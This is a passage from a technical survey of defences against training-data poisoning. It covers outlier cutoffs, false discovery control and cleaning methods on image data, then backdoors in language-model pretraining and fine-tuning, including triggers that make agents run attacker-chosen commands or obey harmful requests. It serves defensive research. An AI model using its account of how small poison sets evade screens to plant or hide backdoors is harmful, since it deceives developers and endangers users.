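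Experiments support a limited benefit from larger batches. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes* varied the number of CIFAR-10 images each client used per step from 64 to 2,500, with similar data on every client. Several methods of combining the clients' updates became more robust to one attack as the number grew, because the honest updates varied less. All but one of these methods still failed to reach acceptable accuracy.

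### Poison that arrives together in time

A defender who collects data continuously can also use the order in which examples arrive. If a contributor uploads 500 poisoned examples in a row, those examples may make up 1% of the year's data but all of the data from one afternoon. The defender can average scores by day or by hour, treating each period as a source, and the arithmetic above then applies.

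The Hampel rule can fail when applied in a sliding window that is too small. If 500 poisoned examples occur in a row, any window of fewer than 1,000 examples centred on them is mostly poisoned, so the rule can accept the poisoned examples and flag the clean ones around them. A window of 5,000 limits the poisoned share to 10%.

There is a further complication when each value depends on the one before. Suppose a daily average score follows

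xₜ = 0.9xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The usual test predicts each day from the previous one and flags large prediction errors. Now let poison raise the score by 10 on five consecutive days. On the first day, the prediction error rises by 10. On each of the next four it rises by only 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, because the prediction already includes the previous day's poison. On the first clean day afterwards, the prediction is too high, and the error falls by 9. The test therefore flags the first poisoned day and an innocent one and misses the other four.

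*Meta heuristic Methods for Outliers Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2013) describes this combination of masking and false flags as a common problem when outliers are close in time. It credits Bruce and Martin with the first method for such patches of outliers, which tested blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones.

Justel, Peña and Tsay (2001), in *Detection of Outlier Patches in Autoregressive Time Series*, improved on a method that uses Gibbs sampling, a simulation technique that updates one unknown at a time given the current values of the others. They showed that the standard version can be extremely inefficient when masking and swamping are severe. The example above suggests that this is because a day looks clean while the sampler treats its neighbours as clean, so the sampler rarely relabels the whole patch.

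Their procedure uses the sampler only to find the possible start and end of a patch, where prediction errors are large. It then interpolates all the values in between as a block, using the data outside it. They report that this worked on simulated and real series. The method needs a series with a regular pattern over time, so it suits daily averages better than a set of individual pictures.

In models that keep training on new data, the problem develops more slowly. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* compared several defences over many rounds of training and found that the attack success rate eventually approached 100% under all of them, even when the clients' data did not change. Each screen let a few bad updates through per round, and their effect accumulated in the model. If ten bad updates arrive each round and a screen stops 98% of them, 200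 still get through over 1,000 rounds. The paper proposes adding a second model to classify inputs that the main model assigns to the suspected target label. The server trains this second model from scratch on screened clients and stops early, before the remaining poison takes effect.

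## Setting the cutoff and checking what was removed

Even if a screen ranks every poisoned example above every clean one, a defender who deletes too far down the ranking will remove clean examples. Cutoff rules differ most when there is no poison, since everything they remove is then clean. The table compares five rules on 50,000 clean examples in ten equal classes, assuming the data suit each rule.

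| Rule | What the defender must know | Clean examples removed when there is no poison |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1.5 times the assumed poison count (500 per class) | An upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | 7,500 |
| 3.5 MADs from the median | That clean scores are roughly normal and outnumber the poison | About 23 |
| 97.5% chi-squared quantile | The clean mean and covariance of normally distributed features | About 1,250 |
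| False discovery rate of 5% | The distribution of clean scores, including its tails | None in about 95% of classes |
| 1% cutoff calibrated on clean references | A few examples per class that are certainly clean | About 500 |

The MAD rule removes few examples only for some score distributions. With skewed scores, such as squared distances, it can remove thousands. The chi-squared quantile cutoff is designed to remove 2.5% of the clean data, regardless of the dataset's size.

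### How a removal budget turns masking into swamping

Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as they assume are poisoned, so a wrong guess does harm in either direction. In the bird class, which contains 500 poisoned pictures of planes, a defender who assumes 100 removes 150 pictures and leaves at least 350 of the planes. A defender who assumes 1,000 removes 1,500 pictures, at least 1,000 of them birds.

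Hayase and colleagues varied how many pictures SPECTRE removed in three pixel attacks. Once it had removed as many pictures as the attacker had added, removing more caught little extra poison. Removing 50% more pictures than the estimated number of poisoned ones therefore helps mainly when that estimate is wrong, and does little to catch poisoned pictures that SPECTRE ranked too low.

Masking has a different effect under a budget than under a cutoff. If the planes' scores fall below a cutoff, the defender may remove nothing, and the class stays as it was. With a budget, the defender removes 750 pictures regardless. If the planes rank below the birds, all 750 are birds, which leaves 4,250 birds and 500 planes, and the poisoned share rises from 9.1% to 10.5%. A second round with the same result raises it to 12.5%. The ceiling on the planes' z-score also falls, from 3.16 to 2.92 after the first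 round, so a cutoff of 3 can no longer catch a tight cluster at any distance. (The plain spectral filter spent its budget this way in some of Hayase and colleagues' tests, where the backdoor came out stronger.)

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called Meta-Sift, set to remove 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 data that contained 500 poisoned ones. It found at most 105 of the poisoned images on average, so about nine in ten of the images it removed were clean.

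Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) object in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers* that a defender will rarely know how many examples are poisoned. They tested the spectral filter with one threshold for all classes, set to remove half of the clean data. The attack used 1,000 pictures of planes, each with one pixel slightly altered. The filter caught between 44% and 67% of them, depending on the size of the alteration. For the three faintest alterations it caught less than half, so deleting half of the dataset at random would have removed more of them. The backdoor survived retraining, and accuracy on clean pictures fell.

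A budget is safer as an upper limit on removals, combined with a cutoff that each example must also exceed.

### Controlling the share of false flags

The earlier cutoff of 4.4 for 5,500 scores limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of flagging even one clean example, to 5%. A defender who expects to find hundreds of poisoned examples can usually tolerate flagging a few clean ones, and may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean examples among those flagged (counted as zero if the screen flags nothing).

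The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cutoff using p-values. An example's p-value is the probability that a clean example would have an outlier score at least as extreme. The defender sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and compares the ith one with a limit of iα/n, where α is the false discovery rate they will accept. They find the last p-value below its limit and flag that example and all those before it.

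The Benjamini–Hochberg limit loosens as more examples have low p-values, which helps it catch clusters. Suppose the defender knows the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores, and 500 identical planes score 3 standard deviations from that mean. Each plane has a p-value of 0.0027. Holding the family-wise error rate to 5% would require a p-value below about 0.000009, so that rule would miss every plane. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the planes rank at about 500 in the list, where the limit is 0.0047, so the procedure flags all of them, along with about 24 birds. If there were only one plane at that distance, the procedure would not flag it.

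The difference between the rules grows with the size of the dataset. Cerioli and Farcomeni, in *Error rates for multivariate outlier detection*, simulated 2,000 examples with 50 features and shifted a tenth of them by 1.2 standard deviations in every feature. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% falsely flagged an average of 8.4 of the 1,800 clean examples, compared with 0.07 for family-wise control. A third rule, which tested every example at the 5% level once there was evidence of at least one outlier, falsely flagged 83. On data without outliers, all three rules flagged at least one example in slightly under 5% of the simulated datasets.

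The p-values must be accurate for this to work. Cerioli and Farcomeni warn that the usual large-sample distributions can fit poorly even with hundreds of examples. They use a scaled beta distribution for examples that contributed to the robust mean and covariance, and a scaled F distribution for those left out. Examples in the fit pull the estimates towards themselves, which tends to make their distances smaller. The p-values also depend on one another because they share those estimates, but this barely mattered in Cerioli and Farcomeni's simulations. Near-duplicate examples can cause much stronger dependence.

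They also tried the rules on two real datasets, using α = 5% for fragments of recycled glass and 1% for emails.

| Rule | Ceramic fragments found, of 3 | Glass fragments wrongly flagged, of 109 | Spam found, of 30 | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged, of 2,456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-wise control | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 3 | 4 | 13 | 27 |
| No correction | 3 | 12 | 20 | 202 |

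Cerioli and Farcomeni recommend controlling the false discovery rate for datasets with thousands of examples, and consider it a good balance in the email test. But 27 of the 40 emails flagged this way were legitimate, or 68% instead of the intended 1%. They estimated that share at only 3.2%. The likely cause is that word counts aren't normally distributed, even after taking logarithms. The uncorrected rule's results support this explanation, since it flagged 8.2% of the legitimate emails instead of about 1%. Neural representations may have heavy tails too, so a defender shouldn't assume the nominal rate is accurate.

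### Calibrating on clean references

A clean reference set lets the defender measure clean scores directly. In SCR, Yang and colleagues score the m clean references of a suspicious class along the direction of its shared shift, and flag examples that score above

τ = s̄ + t × σ̂ × √(1 + 1/m)

Here s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores, and t is the 1 − β quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. β is the share of clean examples that should exceed the cutoff, and is 1% by default. The t-distribution allows for error in σ̂, and the square root allows for error in s̄.

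With 30 references, the cutoff is 2.50 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly. The cutoff rises to 2.96 with ten references and to 8.0 with three, which is too high to catch many clusters. To score a reference, SCR rebuilds it from the others. If SCR also used the reference itself, the rebuilt version would match almost perfectly, and the cutoff would be too low.

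The formula uses an ordinary mean and standard deviation, so poisoned examples among the references can cause masking again. Suppose the clean reference scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each poisoned example scores 10. One poisoned example among the 30 references would raise the cutoff from 2.5 to about 5.5. Four would raise it to about 10.3, which is above the poisoned examples' scores.

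Such mistakes are plausible. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had an altered picture but kept the original label. They also cite a detector that did worse than chance after a single poisoned image got into its set of 100 reference images.

### Why most of the flagged examples can be clean

The share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned is called the precision. It depends on how common poison is. If a share π of the dataset is poisoned, and the true and false positive rates are T and F, then

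precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

On CIFAR-10, SCR flags an average of 99.7% of poisoned examples and about 2% of clean ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 50,000 examples with 500 poisoned, it would flag about 499 poisoned examples and 990 clean ones, so only one flagged example in three would be poisoned. At this level of poisoning, the false positive rate would have to be about 1% for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, and 0.11% for nine in ten.

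Yang and colleagues' results for individual attacks on CIFAR-10 agree with this. In the seven attacks that poisoned 1% of the data, the precision calculated from their rates ranged from 22% to 64% and averaged 41%. In the four that poisoned 5%, it ranged from 71% to 88%, largely because there were more poisoned examples to find.

A false positive rate for the whole dataset can also hide a large loss in one class. Xiang and colleagues tested activation clustering on only the attacked class and assumed that the defender would always discard the right cluster. The false positive rate for the whole dataset was still about 3.6%, which they point out is roughly 1,800 of the 5,000 clean pictures in that class.

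SCR has the same problem when classes are small. On CIFAR-100, its average false positive rate is only 0.43%, or about 210 pictures. If they all come from the attacked class, that class loses about 42% of its 500 clean pictures. For the TaCT attack, the reported rate implies a loss of about 490 of the 500, so SCR catches all the poison by flagging nearly the whole class.

### Which clean examples are lost

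A false positive rate of 1% could mean losing one in every hundred examples of each kind, or every example of one rare kind. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 bird photographs were taken at night. They make up 1% of the class and resemble one another, so a sensitive screen may treat them as a poisoned cluster. SPECTRE can find poisoned clusters smaller than that, so it could also flag groups of clean examples. Losing the night-time photographs would hardly change the model's overall accuracy on birds, but the model might no longer recognize birds at night.

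*FR-Train* (2020) gives some indirect evidence that cleaning can harm subgroups. It combined data cleaning with three training methods that aim to treat groups fairly, and tested them on poisoned versions of a criminal-justice dataset and a census dataset. Cleaning first did not always improve accuracy and fairness, and sometimes reduced them. One possible cause is that cleaning removed unusual clean examples, but other causes could explain the same results.

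*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes a defence against poison that sits close to the clean data of its class but looks unusual within its subgroup. The defence finds the examples that cause the most variation in each subgroup and picks out several sets to consider removing. It then retrains without each set and removes the one whose absence gives the best score on a clean validation set. The score is accuracy, with a penalty if the unfairness towards any subgroup exceeds a limit.

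This check needs enough validation examples from each subgroup. With 50 pictures and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

### Cleaning from verified examples

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses poisoned examples that the defender has already confirmed. By default, it needs 22 verified images from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

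1. Train a feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that pictures with the same label lie close together.
2. Measure how similar each training picture is to each verified picture.
3. Average the verified labels (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), with weights that grow exponentially with similarity.
4. Remove the picture if the average is at least 0.5.

Together, the two poisoned pictures must weigh at least as much as the 20 clean ones, so each needs ten times the weight of a typical clean one. This cutoff doesn't require guessing how many examples are poisoned. If inspection finds no poison, every score is zero and SAGE removes nothing.

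Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on attacks that have no trigger and aim to get one chosen test picture misclassified. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in all, of which 35–51% were clean. After retraining, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15–100% without a defence. EPIC, a competing method, matched SAGE's 5% on one of these attacks but removed about 20,000 pictures, while SAGE removed about 900.

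SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors, reducing attack success from about 90–94% to 13–46%. FLARE achieved lower rates on all four, but the retrained models classified only 46–55% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

SAGE removed far fewer clean pictures when the verified clean examples were balanced across classes. Han and colleagues report that it removed about 180–220 with clean examples from every class and 1,500–2,200 with clean examples drawn at random. The 180–220 figure is uncertain, because their separate counts for the same attacks imply 350–510. When twenty examples are drawn at random from ten equal classes, about 1.2 classes on average have none. A clean picture from one of those classes may look more like a verified poison than like any verified clean example.

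The figure of 22 also leaves out the work of finding the two poisoned pictures. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a defender who inspects pictures at random needs to check about 200 to find two, even if they never miss one.

### Checking the flagged examples before deletion

The first check is to plot each example's ordinary Mahalanobis distance against its robust one. Without outliers, the points lie close to the diagonal. A robust distance far above the ordinary one reveals masking. In the earlier case of 64 features, with 500 near-identical planes at Δ = 10, a typical bird is at about 8.3 on the ordinary axis and 8.0 on the robust one if the robust fit has recovered the clean mean and covariance. The planes are at 3.0 and 10, so they are among the most central points by the ordinary distance but above the usual cutoff of 9.4 by the robust one.

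An unremarkable plot is weaker evidence, because the robust fit may have included the poisoned examples, as FastMCD often does when they form a tight cluster. Both distances are then wrong in the same way, and the poisoned points stay near the diagonal.

The defender should therefore repeat the fit from other starting subsets and compare the lists of flagged examples. Agreement between random starts can be misleading. In the bird class with 64 features, only one random start in 490 contains no poison, so 100 starts have an 18% chance of including a clean one. A better check starts one run from clean references and another from the suspicious cluster. If the two runs settle on different groups, the defender should inspect both.

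The layer and the number of dimensions also need varying. SPECTRE worked only with about 55 or fewer dimensions on one attack with 500 poisoned pictures, but needed about 85 or more on another attack with 31.

Hayase and colleagues also use the average outlier score to find the attacked class. They compute it for every class and every number of dimensions, then choose the class with the highest score. This method identified the right class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. But some class always has the highest score, even in clean data, so the ranking cannot establish that an attack took place.

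Xiang and colleagues test a suspicious cluster by blurring its pictures slightly and counting how many the model then classifies differently. Blurring removes a faint one-pixel mark, so the model calls many of the marked planes labeled "bird" planes again, while it still classifies most clean birds as birds. On their single-source attacks, discarding the clusters whose classifications changed most removed 96–99% of the poison and at most 0.4% of the clean data. A large patch could survive the blurring, so a cluster that passes this test may still be poisoned.

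### Planting test clusters

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can measure how well the screen detects one they plant themselves. They copy the dataset, add a mark to some pictures, give those pictures a wrong label, train a model on the copy, and run the screen without using the record of which pictures they altered. The share of altered pictures that the screen flags estimates its true positive rate for that kind of attack. The defender should try several marks, classes and cluster sizes, because a screen that detects a cluster of 500 altered pictures may miss a cluster of 62.

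Each planted cluster counts as one trial, because the screen tends to catch or miss it as a whole. If the screen catches ten out of ten, the defender can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% of such clusters. To be equally confident that it catches at least 95%, the defender needs it to catch 59 out of 59.

Each trial requires training a new model, which takes a lot of compute. Planting several clusters in one copy of the data saves time but can interfere with the screen. If half of the classes contain a planted cluster, a comparison by median and median absolute deviation (MAD) no longer has a clean majority. Adding 500 marked pictures to a bird class that already holds 500 poisoned pictures of planes raises the class's poisoned share to 16.7%, which can hide both clusters from a mean-based score.

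Another option is to add artificial points directly to the representations, at a chosen distance and direction. This takes less compute because it needs no retraining. It shows how far out a cluster must be for the screen to find it, but not whether a model would place examples with a real trigger that far out.

### Retraining and comparing with random removal

The last check is to retrain on the remaining data. A fall in attack success could result from having less data, so the comparison needs a control that removes the same number of examples from each class at random.

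Yang and colleagues ran this control for SCR. They also trained models on the data with exactly the poisoned examples removed ("perfect removal") and on the original data without any attack. The table gives averages across their attacks, in percent.

| Dataset and training data | Overall accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random removal | 94.58 | 93.56 | 92.55 |
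| CIFAR-10, perfect removal | 94.87 | 1.11 | 95.26 |
| CIFAR-10, SCR | 94.61 | 0.54 | 92.95 |
| CIFAR-10, never poisoned | 94.97 | – | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-100, random removal | 74.34 | 66.52 | 74.78 |
| CIFAR-100, perfect removal | 74.62 | 0.20 | 89.89 |
| CIFAR-100, SCR | 74.75 | 0.08 | 86.33 |
| CIFAR-100, never poisoned | 74.54 | – | 87.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, random removal | 62.87 | 59.59 | 67.56 |
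| Tiny ImageNet, perfect removal | 62.98 | 1.12 | 88.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SCR | 63.11 | 0.12 | 85.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet, never poisoned | 62.96 | – | 82.00 |

Random removal left the attacks highly effective, so SCR's success comes from removing the right examples. On every dataset, overall accuracy with SCR is within 0.3 points of overall accuracy with perfect removal.

Accuracy fell more in the target class, where SCR scored below perfect removal by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. This is hard to see in overall accuracy, because a loss of 3.6 points in one class out of 100 lowers the overall figure by less than 0.04 points. The missing clean pictures may also explain why attack success is lower after SCR than after perfect removal. A model trained on fewer examples of the target class probably predicts that class less often, whether or not a trigger is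 present.

Compared with models trained on data that was never poisoned, SCR's target-class accuracy is slightly higher on CIFAR-10, slightly lower on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. These comparisons are less reliable, partly because Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so one picture changes the result by 2 points. Perfect removal also gives higher accuracy than the unpoisoned data on all three datasets, by up to 6 points, which better data cannot explain.

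A defender can run the random control and measure per-class accuracy on any dataset. With a planted trigger, they can also measure attack success by removing the flagged examples, retraining, and testing the model on pictures that carry the trigger.

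## Screening text used to train language models

The attacker's choice of the bird label gave the defender a small group to screen. The documents used to pretrain a language model have no labels. They come mostly from the web, and the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in them. Fine-tuning follows and uses a much smaller set of examples, such as prompts with good answers.

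Some screens need class labels, which pretraining data lacks. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier filter that removes words strongly correlated with one label, and notes that the filter works only for text classification. Neural Cleanse and SCR compare classes, so they can't run on pretraining data either. A defender can group documents by website, date or topic instead, but the poison may be spread across all the groups.

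Web text also contains many tight clusters that nobody planted. Licence notices, cookie warnings and product pages often come from templates and differ by only a few words. Deleting near-duplicates removes some of these, but pages with the same template and different contents can remain.

A defender looking for clusters usually converts each document into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text. Embeddings mainly reflect topic, language and format, so a trigger of a few words in a long document may change the embedding very little.

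### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The poisoned share of pretraining data can also be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents an attacker needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

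The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Anthropic writes in its account of the study that gibberish is easy to measure during pretraining, while many other backdoors can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning. It adds that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

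Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. There, the researchers taught a model to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

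Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive later fine-tuning.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

Some backdoors survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack worked on 92.7% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string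 as the trigger, the success rate for the largest model was 10.5%.

The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked when 0.0005% of the training tokens were poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. However, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

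The poisoned documents were also much more varied than the gibberish ones. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write them on up to 10,000 technical topics and in up to 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages. They varied the documents to make the backdoor work in many situations, but the variety probably scatters the documents across any embedding that reflects topic and style. In most configurations, documents that described the trigger and its effect in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues point out that such prose contains no conversation template for a defender to filter on. The poisoned model's own representations might still group these documents, as they did the marked planes.

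*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a different attack, which places text in public discussions to make models prefer one entity over another. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on instructions reduced the difference to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. Larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15% of theirs.

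In this study, larger models kept less of the poison's effect, but in Hu and colleagues' study, the attack succeeded more often on larger models. The studies used different attacks and different later training, and either difference could explain why the results differ.

### The spectral condition at pretraining scale

The spectral filter's guarantee requires the clean and poisoned means to be at least √(6/ε) apart, in units of σ, the largest clean standard deviation in any direction. For 250 documents among 10 million, ε is 0.0025%, so the required distance is

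Δ = √(6/0.000025) ≈ 490

Text embeddings are unlikely to have clusters that far away. Suppose each embedding has 4,096 features and is scaled to length 1, and that the embeddings average to roughly zero. The variances of the features then add up to about 1, so the largest is at least 1/4,096 and σ is at least 1/64. The poisoned mean cannot be more than 1 from the centre, so Δ cannot exceed 64. In practice the limit is lower, because real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others.

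The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the filter removed most of the marked planes at about half the distance the theorem requires. A less cautious estimate uses the variance that the poison adds, about εΔ² along the line between the two means. If clean documents hardly vary along that line, it becomes the direction of greatest variance once Δ reaches about 200, which is still more than the example allows.

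Whitening with the exact clean covariance, which SPECTRE is designed to estimate, would reduce the required distance a lot. But even in clean whitened data, some directions vary slightly more than others by chance. With 4,096 features and 10 million documents, the poison would stand out from this noise only at a distance of roughly 28 clean standard deviations.

Masking is hardly a problem at this scale. A cluster at Δ = 10 moves the mean of all 10 million documents by only 0.00025 standard deviations, so the mean and standard deviation work about as well as the median and MAD. The difficulty is finding which direction to use. If the defender knew it and the clean scores were normal, a cutoff of 5.8 would catch nearly the whole cluster, with a 5% chance of flagging any clean document.

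For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the required distance also grows with the square root of the dataset's size. If clean documents were as long on average as the poisoned ones, 250 poisoned documents would require a Δ of about 410 in the 600-million-parameter model's data and about 1,900 in the 13-billion-parameter model's data, although the attack worked equally well on both models.

### Screening smaller groups of documents

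The required distance is much easier to reach in smaller groups, provided the poison is concentrated in one of them. The table assumes that all 250 poisoned documents are in the same group.

| Documents in the group | Poisoned share (ε) | Δ required by the guarantee | Δ by the less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 490 | 200 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 155 | 63 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 49 | 20 |
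| 10,000 | 2.5% | 15 | 6.4 |
| 2,500 | 10% | 7.7 | 3.3 |

If the attacker posted everything on one website, grouping documents by source could bring the cluster within the range covered by the guarantee. Random groups of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.25 poisoned documents, so most would contain none. If the attacker spread the poisoned documents evenly over ten websites, each supplying 10,000 documents in total, each group would contain 25 poisoned documents, and the distance required by the guarantee would rise from 15 to 49.

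Dividing 10 million documents into groups of 10,000 also gives the defender 1,000 groups to judge, many of which will contain natural clusters. A screen that wrongly flags 1% of documents would flag about 100,000 clean ones across the whole dataset. Losing 1% of the data may be acceptable, but 100,000 documents are too many to check by hand for the 250 poisoned ones.

The defender might not need to find all 250 poisoned documents. In the gibberish experiments, 100 were too few for the attack to work, so removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough to stop it. But an attacker can add more. If there are 2,500 poisoned documents, the screen has to catch 96% of them to leave only 100.

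### Clustering screens on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share. Adding 250 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones gives an ε of 20%, and adding them to 100,000 gives 0.25%.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested two clustering screens on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. CUBE reduces the model's representations to a few dimensions and looks for dense groups. GraCeFul clusters examples by their gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make each example's answer more likely. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data. The trigger was either rare words, a fixed sentence, several words placed in different parts of the prompt, or a biblical writing style. Every poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click on a malicious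 link.

CUBE caught at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every test but also flagged many clean ones. On the FreebaseQA dataset, with rare words as the trigger, its scores imply that it flagged about 1,520 of 4,500 clean examples. GraCeFul caught all the poisoned examples in that test and flagged no clean ones.

On another dataset, WebQA, GraCeFul missed about 11% of the poisoned examples, or roughly 35 to 39, yet the attack's success rate after retraining was zero.

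The clustering screens did worse when the data contained no poison. The table shows the percentage of examples each method kept in that case.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.5 | 52.5 | 89.4 |
| FreebaseQA | 66.2 | 95.7 | 99.9 |
| CoQA | 56.8 | 77.6 | 99.9 |
| NQ | 91.2 | 91.7 | 99.4 |

GraCeFul would have thrown away almost half of a clean WebQA dataset. Natural groups in the text are a likely reason.

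### How GradSentry scores each example

GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues' own method, doesn't look for clusters of examples. It scores each example by the shape of its gradient.

1. **Gradient.** Run the model on one prompt and answer, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer's weights. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the answer, and the output layer turns the final representation into a probability for each possible next token. The gradient is a matrix, and GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of its rows and columns to save time.
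2. **Singular values.** Compute the 16 largest singular values of that matrix. Each measures how strongly the gradient acts in one direction.
3. **Entropy.** Divide each singular value by the sum of all 16 to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and compute H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16. The score is 0 if one direction accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 count equally.
4. **Cutoff.** Draw a smooth curve through the distribution of scores in the whole dataset. If it has two peaks, put the cutoff at the lowest point between them, and otherwise use 0.7. Remove every example that scores above the cutoff.

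For example, with four singular values instead of 16, values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.51, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92. Scaling all the values equally doesn't change the entropy, so an attacker can't lower it just by making the gradient smaller.

Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because they have to both preserve the model's normal behaviour and teach it the backdoor, which spreads the gradient over more directions. Each score depends only on the example and the model, so the method doesn't require the poisoned examples to form a recognizable group. Other examples matter only when the defender sets the cutoff. Because high scores always count as suspicious, the method also doesn't assume that poisoned examples are a minority.

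### GradSentry's results at different levels of poison

Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry detected every poisoned example at every level. Its F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, averaged 82% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned and 99% when more than half was. Both clustering methods scored 50% or less when more than half of the data was poisoned.

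GradSentry's F1 score is lower when a smaller share of the data is poisoned, mostly because there are fewer poisoned examples to find. If it flagged the same percentage of clean examples as it did on unpoisoned data, its average F1 score would be about 72% with 1% poison and 86% with 5%. The score also varies widely between datasets. On WebQA with 1% poison, GradSentry would flag about ten clean examples for every poisoned one under the same assumption.

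When 10% of the data was poisoned, removing the examples GradSentry flagged cut the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, down from between 50% and 99.5%. GradSentry took 20–50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so screening 10 million examples of similar length would take about two to six days. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning data and say that its use in pretraining needs more research.

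Answer length may partly explain GradSentry's success. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model is trained to predict, which in fine-tuning usually means only the answer's tokens. A one-token answer therefore produces a gradient with a single direction and an entropy of zero. All the attacks added the same phrase and link to the answer, which made it longer and less predictable. GradSentry might miss an attack that replaces one short answer with another, and it might flag clean answers that are long and unusual.

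Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the screen works, adds harmless sentences to the prompt, and puts part of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still found all the poison, but the answers still ended with the malicious text, so this test does not rule out answer length as the explanation. The researchers did not test an attacker who directly searches for poisoned text with a low entropy score.

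The cutoff can also fail when the scores clearly separate poisoned from clean examples. When Zhao and colleagues used weights from the middle of the network instead of the output layer, the automatic cutoff for the best of these weights gave an F1 score of 18.18%, the same as flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. The best possible cutoff on the same scores would have given 95.4%. Good cutoffs vary between models, from about 0.70 to 0.80, so the fixed value of 0.7 could remove a lot of clean data for some models.

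Preference data, which developers also use in fine-tuning, would need different features. Each example contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some prompts and swapping their labels. Embedding each answer separately would miss the swap because the answers themselves don't change. A defender could instead subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's and look for a group of differences that point in the opposite direction from most. However, honest disagreements between labelers could look similar.

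### Tracing a bad answer back to the training data

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes representation gradient tracing, a method for finding the training examples that caused a bad answer the model has already given.

1. Choose a layer by comparing each layer's representations with those of the layer before, and take the one where they are least similar. If there is no clear minimum, use the last layer.
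2. For each training example, record the representation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the answer. The first summarizes the prompt, and the second shows how the representation would have to change to produce the answer.
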